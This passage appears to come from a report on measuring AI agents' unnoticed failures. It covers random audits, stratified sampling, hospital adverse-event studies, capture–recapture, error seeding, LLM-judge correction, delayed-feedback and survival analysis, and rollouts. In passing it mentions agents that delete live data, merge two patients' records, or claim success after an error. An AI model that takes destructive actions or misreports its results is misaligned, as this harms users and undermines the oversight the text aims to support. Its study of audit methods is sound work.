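If an agent did this once in 1,000 jobs and an engineer once in 10,000, the share would be at least 90%, and "coincidence" would be a poor description. If both did it equally often, Amazon's use of the word would be fair. Amazon's statement that a person could have made the same mistake shows only that the human rate, r_h, is not zero.

Neither side published figures for r_a or r_h, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. Amazon later began requiring a second person's review before staff get access to live systems. This would help either way, since it makes it harder for an engineer or an agent to delete something alone.

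## Random audits and estimates of what nobody reported

A developer can estimate how many failures nobody has noticed by picking runs at random and checking each one thoroughly, whether or not the user complained. Tracing bugs to an agent's changes starts with bugs that somebody has already noticed.

### Estimating a failure rate from a random sample

Suppose an agent completes 50,000 runs a month. The developer chooses 400 of them at random, and reviewers find 20 failures. The estimated failure rate p̂ is 20/400, or 5%, and with n audited runs the 95% interval is about

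p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This gives a failure rate of 5% ± 2.1 percentage points, or about 1,400 to 3,600 failures a month. The method works because a failure that nobody noticed is as likely to enter the sample as one that angered a user. If users complained about two of the 20 failures in the sample, complaints miss about 90% of all failures, although with so few failures the true share could plausibly be between 68% and 99%.

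The margin of error depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of runs, so 400 audits would give about the same margin for an agent with five million runs. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits.

Without random selection, the audits would reveal very little about the other 49,600 runs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which develops audit methods for model outputs, works out what the checked cases establish by themselves. In this example, they establish only that the total number of failures is between 20 and 49,620. Random selection is hard to achieve if some users don't let reviewers read their work. The estimate then covers only the users who agreed, and the others may have more sensitive tasks.

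### When an audit finds no failures

If reviewers check n runs and find no failures, the failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p that is reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce n clean audits only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean audits, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For the agent with 50,000 runs a month, that still allows up to 500 failures a month. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, reviewers would have to audit 30,000 runs without finding a failure. At 20 minutes per run, this would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

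The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they look at. If they recognise only half, the bound after 300 clean audits is 2%.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading roughly 100 trajectories closely to learn what kinds of failure occur, but warns that this cannot give a stable rate for rare failures. By the rule above, even finding no failures in 100 trajectories would leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

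A developer can also audit the runs that a monitor has cleared. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, similarly had reviewers check 600 of the records that its initial filter had discarded. They found four that the filter should have kept, or 0.67%, and the true share is probably below about 1.5%. At a rate of 0.67%, 100,000 cleared agent runs would include about 670 failures.

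### Sampling high-stakes runs more heavily

Severe failures are often too rare for a simple random sample to catch reliably. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 monthly runs can delete data or move money, and 4% of those fail. A random sample of 740 runs would include about 15 of the 1,000, and there would be a 54% chance that none of the 15 had failed.

The developer can instead audit a quarter of the high-stakes runs and 1% of the others:

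| Runs | Total | Audited | Failures found | Runs each audit represents | Estimated failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can delete data or move money | 1,000 | 250 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| All others | 49,000 | 490 | 5 | 100 | 500 |

Dividing the 15 failures by the 740 audits would give a rate of 2.0%, which is too high because the sample contains so many risky runs. To correct for this, the developer weights each failure by the inverse of its run's chance of selection:

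F = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if audited run i failed and 0 if it did not, and πᵢ is the chance that the developer would select that run. The total is 540 failures, or 1.1%. If yᵢ is instead the amount of harm that run i did, the same formula estimates the total harm.

However, the estimate for ordinary runs becomes less precise, because finding one more failure in that sample would raise the estimated total by 100. The developer still has to sample ordinary runs, because it may have misjudged which runs are risky. For example, the developer might well have classed merging duplicate entries in a list as ordinary work before the clinic's agent merged the entries of two different patients.

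Grouping the runs poorly makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* groups outputs by the model's stated confidence. The estimate stays valid even if that confidence is unrelated to accuracy, because reviewers sample randomly within each group.

Reweighting requires knowing each case's chance of selection. Bai and colleagues chose later batches of tasks based on patterns in the first, which helped them find new kinds of security failure but left them without probabilities to weight by. Another solution is to leave deliberately chosen cases out of the estimate. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) used an agent to label more than 1,000 records. People then checked 293 random records and 35 that the agent had been unsure about, but the researchers estimated the agent's accuracy from the random ones alone.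 The checkers could see the agent's labels when they settled on their final ones, so the researchers treat the resulting precision as an upper limit. Reviewers of agent runs might likewise be too lenient if they read the agent's own report first.

### What hospitals found in patient records

Hospitals have used random audits for years because staff report few of the injuries that medical care causes, which are called adverse events. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events in a random sample of 795 patients from three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes.

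| Method | Closest equivalent for agents | Adverse events found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff report events voluntarily | Complaints | 4 (1%) |
| A program scans the codes entered at discharge | Usage telemetry | 35 (9%) |
| Trained reviewers read the records | Random audit | 354 (90%) |

A hospital that relied on voluntary reports would have known about four of the 393 events. Staff were not much more likely to report severe events, and they reported none of the eight that ended in death. Record review also missed some deaths. According to the study, it found four of the eight, and the program found the other four.

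Classen and colleagues counted any unintended injury to which medical care contributed, without assessing whether it was preventable, so these events were not all mistakes. All of the researchers had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), which developed the review method and helped pay for the study.

Other studies have found the same problem to varying degrees. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review of earlier research in which voluntary reports found about 4% as many events as record review. HHS OIG's *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department, also counted events that hospitals' other monitoring systems had picked up. Hospitals had still missed 49%, down from 86% in HHS OIG's 2012 report. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More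 than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases. Some of these staff evidently knew what had happened, like a user who sees an agent's mistake but doesn't think it worth mentioning.

### Triggers and what they cost

Reading a whole patient record takes a long time, so the reviewers in Classen and colleagues' study looked for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong, such as an order to stop a medication or a dose of an antidote. When reviewers found one, they read further to see whether the patient had been harmed, and a doctor confirmed the result.

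Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes the usual routine for reviewing patient records. Two reviewers each read ten records every two weeks and spend at most 20 minutes on each. This takes less than seven hours in total, plus the doctor's time. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 20 random records a month for four years at a Swedish university hospital. Reviewing 20 records takes little time, but they are too few to judge a single month. If a third of patients suffer an adverse event, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

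The time limit also means that reviewers miss some events. IHI (2009) says that its method is for tracking a rate over time, not for finding every event. At one hospital, Classen and colleagues found that the method had identified 94.9% of the patients who were known to have suffered an event after a much more thorough review of all the available information. A developer could review a small part of its audit sample more thoroughly to learn how much its normal reviews miss.

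For agents, triggers might include an error message followed by a claim of success, a bulk deletion, or a merge of two records with different dates of birth. Software can search for these in every run. But if reviewers read only the runs with a trigger, they cannot estimate the overall failure rate. The gym's billing code would probably set off none of these triggers, so reviewers also have to audit some runs that look normal.

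### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many failures reviewers have overlooked. Biologists developed it to count wild animals, and *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces it to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

Suppose two reviewers independently check the same runs. Anna finds 40 failures, Ben finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Ben found 20 of Anna's 40, so he seems to find about half of all failures. If his 30 are half of the total, there are 60:

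N = a × b / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

where a and b are the numbers that each reviewer found and m is the number that both found. Together, Anna and Ben found 50 different failures (40 + 30 − 20), so they both missed about ten. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives nearly the same total, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 70.

The result is reliable only if Ben is no more likely to find a failure that Anna found than one she missed. Suppose there are 100 failures, including 40 that neither reviewer can recognise. Anna still finds 40 and Ben finds 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have had only about 12 in common (100 × 0.4 × 0.3).

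*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched 2,000 prediction markets in two ways, by keyword and by meaning, which flagged 49 and 56 markets with 30 in common. From that overlap, it estimated a total of 91, which is 16 more than the two searches had found together. Because both searches were likely to miss the same markets, the paper used the estimate to study how its search failed and did not treat it as a total.

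False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If Anna and Ben each add ten false alarms, all different, the formula gives 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. Language models can produce many false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed hardware designs written as code. They rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported failure before it enters the calculation.

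### When both reviewers are language models

Two language models may miss many of the same failures, even if neither sees the other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. A developer who picks the two most accurate models as reviewers may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

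Choosing the same wrong answer differs somewhat from missing the same failure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) offers more direct but much weaker evidence. On six of 46 difficult questions, four models from two companies were all wrong. The sample is too small to show much about how often this happens elsewhere.

These findings are a good reason to treat a capture–recapture estimate from two models as a minimum, if someone has removed the false alarms. This would apply, for example, to an estimate from the two models that Potts and Sudhof used to label conversations. A person who checks the database and a model that reads the trajectory are less likely to miss the same failures. But if each mostly finds what the other misses, they will find few of the same failures and the estimate will be too high.

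### Planting known faults

Error seeding measures what reviewers miss by planting faults for them to find. Programmers used it in the 1970s, and it resembles an older practice of showing radar operators false signals to keep them alert.

Suppose a developer hides 50 faults in an agent's work. Reviewers find 40 of them, or 80%, along with 24 real faults. If they find real faults at the same rate, there are 24 / 0.8 = 30 real faults, and reviewers have missed six.

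Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, however. If reviewers find only 60% of real faults, and they have found 24, then there are 40 in total and they have missed 16. The result also depends on which faults the developer plants, as it did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with programmers.

Mahmud compared how often reviewing models missed real and planted bugs in 42 hardware designs. Each design had one version with a real bug, usually a mistake by a code-writing model, and one with a planted bug. The 12 reviewing models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews, but the planted one in only nine of 504. An estimate from error seeding would therefore have been about nine missed real bugs instead of 28. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to notice because they often change one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake is part of code that looks right throughout.

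A planted fault should count as found only if the reviewer can say what is wrong, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models Mahmud tested, rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

Developers can make the test more realistic by planting faults that an agent really made, such as the discount error in the voucher code. But they can plant only faults that somebody has found. If the undiscovered ones are harder to spot, error seeding will still underestimate their number.

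### Combining human audits with model labels

Human audits are expensive, and language models are cheap but make mistakes. A developer can combine them by having a model judge a large number of runs and using random human audits to correct its results. This is called prediction-powered inference:

p = (judge's failure rate in all runs) + (average of human verdict − judge's verdict in the audited runs)

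Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 runs as failures. People audit 400 of the 10,000 runs at random and find 44 failures (11%), while the judge flagged only 28 of the 400 (7%). The judge's rate is four points too low in the audited runs, so adding four points to its overall 8% gives an estimate of 12% for all runs.

If the judge missed 20 of the 44 failures and raised four false alarms, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the 400 human audits alone. Adding the judge's labels therefore improves precision as much as adding more than 200 human audits would. A very poor judge can make the estimate less precise than human audits alone. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) describes a standard remedy: giving the judge less weight when its labels are inaccurate.

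The estimate does not require an accurate judge. In simulations in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the judges were all wrong on the same cases about 8% of the time. The method's intervals remained valid because people had checked a random sample. Capture–recapture would not have detected these shared mistakes.

Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct all later results is riskier. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded agents on web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is.

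Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches on partly simulated data from four agents. Correcting with fixed error rates gave success rates that were wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human audits, the average error for each agent was below 0.3 percentage points.

In a large simulation, auditing runs more often when the judge's verdict was less certain reduced the variance of the estimate by only about 5% compared with giving every run the same chance of an audit. Simple random audits may be good enough for a developer who wants only the overall failure rate. Auditing high-stakes runs more often is still useful for learning about rare, severe failures.

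None of these studies audited a company's live agent runs. Those would be harder to check than benchmark runs, because benchmarks come with a definition of success and customers often do not write one down.

Companies may also check the results every day and stop as soon as they seem good enough, which makes ordinary 95% intervals unreliable because each look is another chance to be misled. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated such intervals after each of 3,000 runs, the intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of simulations. Intervals designed for repeated looks contained it every time in 99.5% of simulations, but they were wider. Their guarantee of containing the true rate applies only while the agent stays the same, so a developer who releases a new version has to start the count again.

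## Drawing conclusions from evidence that arrives late

Random audits give results within days but take up reviewers' time. Bug reports, disputed payments and other later events take less work to collect, but a developer may have to wait months for them. Users accept work much sooner. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that software projects took a median of 1.2 hours to accept agents' fixes for slow code. In Patel and colleagues' collection of bugs, half of the repairs came at least 88 days after the faulty change.

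### Signals that arrive after the session

Several kinds of records can reveal a failure the user missed. The timings in this table are rough because they depend on the business and on how often people check.

| Signal | What it catches | When it tends to come | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reopened support case | An answer or action that did not solve the problem | Days to weeks | The customer has a new question |
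| Reversed payment | A wrong charge, or goods that never arrived | Days to months | Fraud, or a buyer who regrets the purchase |
| Reconciliation difference | A missing, duplicated or incorrect transaction | At the next comparison of the books | A payment still in transit, or a person's typing error |
| Bug report | Code that fails in use | Days to months | A misunderstanding, or a fault in other software |
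| Security advisory | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | Months to years | A flaw in older code, which more people are now searching |
| Reverted change | Code that the team decided to take out | Hours to weeks | A change of plan |

A developer should count failures rather than signals, because one failure can produce several signals. For example, a customer who never got a refund may reopen the case and then dispute the payment.

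The number of reported flaws can also rise when the software has not got worse. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that this model could find vulnerabilities on its own. Better searching is a likely reason for the jump, and many of the flaws may have been years old.

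### Why a new version looks safer

A new version of an agent usually looks safer than the old one at first, because people have had less time to find its mistakes. Let F(t) be the share of all eventual discoveries that people have made by the time a change is t days old. If they have found d defects so far, the estimated total is

N = d / F(t)

Suppose two versions have each made 10,000 changes:

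| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects found so far | 45 | 18 |
| F(t) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 60 |

The 60% drop in known defects, from 45 to 18, is not evidence of an improvement, because the new version is estimated to end up with 20% more defects than the old one. This doesn't prove that the new version is worse. With only 18 discoveries, its total could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 95. The estimate also depends on F(t), and if the true value were above 0.36, the new version would have the lower estimated total.

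In practice, a version's changes have different ages. The developer can then add up F for all of them and divide the number of defects by the sum:

defect rate = d / Σ F(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the age of change i. Suppose 1,000 changes are old enough for F to be 0.5, and another 1,000 are so new that F is 0.1. Together they count as 600 fully observed changes (500 + 100). If people have found 12 defects, the estimated rate is 2%, not the 0.6% that comes from dividing by 2,000. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, use a more general version of this correction to estimate how many people who click on an advertisement will eventually buy something.

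A developer has to estimate F(t) from older versions, and the delays may have changed since then. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) note in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays in advertising differ between companies and shift over time. If better bug-finding tools had raised the new version's F(t) from 0.3 to 0.6, its 18 defects would imply a total of 30. If users had instead come to trust the agent and checked less, F(t) might be 0.15 and the total 120.

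Short records cause another error. A company with one year of data has never seen a defect that took two years to surface, so its F(t) will be too high and its estimated totals too low.

### Censoring and survival curves

If nobody has found a defect in a change after 30 days, the developer knows only that any discovery will take longer than 30 days. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Counting the change as sound would make the estimated defect rate too low, and leaving it out would make the estimate too high, because every change with a known defect would still be counted.

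A survival curve uses the information that a censored case does provide. It shows the share of changes in which nobody has yet found a defect at each age. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the share that gets through each period and multiplies these shares together:

| Age of the change | Changes that people could observe | Defects found | Share still without a known defect |
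| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–30 days | 1,000 | 20 | 98.0% |
| 31–60 days | 500 | 10 | 96.0% (98% × 98%) |
| 61–90 days | 200 | 2 | 95.1% (96.0% × 99%) |

In this invented example, most changes drop out of the later rows only because they are too new. People have found 32 defects in 1,000 changes, or 3.2%, but the curve gives an estimate of 4.9% within 90 days. The method assumes that the newer changes will turn out like the older ones. If a different version of the agent made the newer changes, the developer needs a separate curve for each version.

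A change can also stop being observable because somebody replaces it. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) gives the example of a line that a programmer rewrites in its second year, in a project that researchers follow for ten. Nobody can delete the original line after that, so if the researchers still count it as at risk of deletion for the other eight years, deletion will look rarer than it was. The same mistake would make an agent's code look safer if people often rewrote it for unrelated reasons, because researchers would still be counting the replaced code when its faults could no longer be found.

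All of these estimates leave out defects that nobody will ever discover. F(t) reaches 1 when people have made every discovery they are going to make, even if half of the defects are still in the program. A survival curve flattens whether no defects remain or people have stopped finding them, and only an audit of the changes that appear sound can distinguish the two cases.

### Survival of agents' code

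*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 software projects between May 2025 and May 2026. At the end, 75.8% of the agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of the people's.

The agents' apparent advantage may arise because their lines were newer on average and had less time to be changed. When Xia and Miller used survival analysis to compare lines within the same project, agents' lines changed at a rate 11% higher than people's. The 95% interval ran from 15% lower to 45% higher, so the two groups may not differ at all.

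The gap was clearer for bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. This is some evidence that agents' accepted code needs more repair, although a bug fix can also change correct lines.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows that conclusions about how soon agents' code is modified can depend on the statistical method. The researchers analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line and what counts as a modification. When they treated each line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that code by the agent Devin was modified sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines in the same project. After the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than chance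 would produce.

When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they also found no clear overall difference, but the result for repairs depended on how they identified bug-fix commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed much better (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller used keyword rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and got a kappa of 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits that one of them had labelled. The higher repair rate is therefore plausible but not settled.

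How long a line of code survives is also a poor measure of its quality, because a wrong line can last for years if nobody reads it, and developers may remove a good one when they add a feature.

### Models of delayed feedback

Advertisers face a similar problem, because a person may click on an advertisement today and buy the product three weeks later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) proposes estimating the chance p that a click will ever lead to a purchase together with how long the purchase takes if it comes. Both can depend on details such as the advertisement and the user.

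For an agent, p would be the chance that people eventually find a defect in a change. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of discovering a remaining defect is the same every day, and let m be the average delay. If nobody has found a defect after a days, the chance that somebody will is

q = p × e^(−a/m) / (1 − p + p × e^(−a/m))

Suppose a change has a 10% chance of producing a bug report, and reports take 50 days to arrive on average. After five days without a report, the chance that one will come is still 9.1%, so the lack of a report is very weak evidence that the change is fine. After 150 days without one, the chance is about 0.5%, and the developer can treat the change as very unlikely to produce a bug report.

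The method depends on modeling the delays accurately. Chapelle assumed an exponential distribution, but Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that real delays often have other shapes, and they estimate the shape from the data. In an advertising dataset described in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), about 59% of purchases came on the first day. If the delays had followed an exponential distribution, 99.8% of purchases would have come within a week, but the later purchases were spread over a long period.

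Safari and colleagues note that Chapelle's model also assumes that the chance of a purchase stays constant over time and that almost no purchases come after a fixed window, which was 30 days in their data. Neither assumption suits agents well, since each new version may change p and some software defects surface after years.

With little data, the model may not be able to separate p, the share of changes with a defect that people will eventually find, from the delay in finding it. If p is 5% for one agent and the average delay is 100 days, people will find about 48 defects in 10,000 changes in the first ten days. If p is 10% for a second agent and the average delay is 200 days, they will find about 49. The second agent makes defective changes at twice the rate, but the counts from the first ten days are too close to show it.

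### Early signs that stand in for later outcomes

A developer can try to predict late failures from early signs instead of waiting for them. Statisticians call an early outcome that stands in for a later one a surrogate. Doctors, for example, may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction. The method uses older data to estimate how early outcomes relate to the final one, then applies that relationship to the early results of a new experiment.

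Suppose that, in older versions of an agent, each extra change that users reverted in the first week went with two extra defects over six months. If a new version reduces early reverts by three per 1,000 changes, the method predicts six fewer defects per 1,000 changes. This requires three assumptions:

- **A fair comparison.** The users who got the new version were otherwise like those who did not, for example because the developer chose them at random.
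- **Surrogacy.** The new version affects later defects only through the early signs.
- **Comparability.** Early signs relate to later defects in the same way as they did in the older data.

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a job-training programme in California. Its estimates from the first six quarters of data were close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), its estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

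The surrogacy assumption is much harder to defend for failures that users miss. More convincing reports can reduce early reverts, just as they reduce complaints, and the method would then wrongly predict fewer defects. Defects could even increase when the method predicts a decrease, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

Companies that run online experiments have seen such reversals. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, describes a test in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, which might look like greater interest, but they gradually came back less often.

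Most participants thought that reversals were rare. At Netflix, two-week results would have led to the same decision as two-month results in 95% of 200 experiments. But the known exceptions include changes to content quality, and a hidden fault in an agent's work is also a quality problem that people may take a long time to notice. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company must run at least some long experiments to check whether a surrogate works.

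### Comparison groups and staggered rollouts

A comparison group can reveal harm even if nobody can identify a single case of it. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 20,000 customers to a new version of a support agent and another 20,000 to the old one. In the following month, 460 customers with the new version reopen a case, compared with 400 with the old one. Customers reopen cases for many reasons, so no investigator could tell which of the 460 did so because of the new version. But a difference this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance, so the new version probably caused some of the reopened cases.

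In a longer experiment of this kind, Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its usual quality measures, including those against clickbait. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years. A user who gradually loses interest has no incident to report, so Facebook could detect the effect only by comparing groups.

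In a staggered rollout, a developer releases the new version to different groups of customers on different dates, ideally in random order. Between the first and last releases, some groups have the new version and others still have the old one. Both experience the same holidays, price rises and outages, so these are less likely to distort the comparison. The developer can also compare work of the same age from both versions, which removes most of the bias in favor of the new version. The comparison ends when the last group gets the new version, unless the developer keeps a small random group on the old one.

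Even when users are randomly assigned to groups, a count of reopened cases makes a version look better if its failures are harder to notice, so reconciliation differences are a safer measure. Harm can also spread between groups, for example when an agent cancels a meeting room that somebody in the other group has booked. Assigning whole companies instead of individual users would reduce this, but the developer would then need many companies.

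### New models arrive before the evidence

The leading model often changes before late evidence can accumulate. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median time at the top was about seven weeks.

If discovery delays followed an exponential distribution with a median of 88 days, people would make only about a third of the eventual discoveries in the first seven weeks. This comparison is rough because the 88-day figure comes from repairs to bugs that reviewers had missed, and because a model can stay in use long after it loses the top position. Still, a company that switches to each new top-ranked model will often choose its next agent before it knows how well the last one worked.

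Evidence that arrives after a developer has replaced an agent version is still useful, because that version's work remains in customers' systems. If the developer of the gym's agent learns after six months that an old version often left refunds out of the billing code it wrote, the developer can warn everyone who still uses that code.
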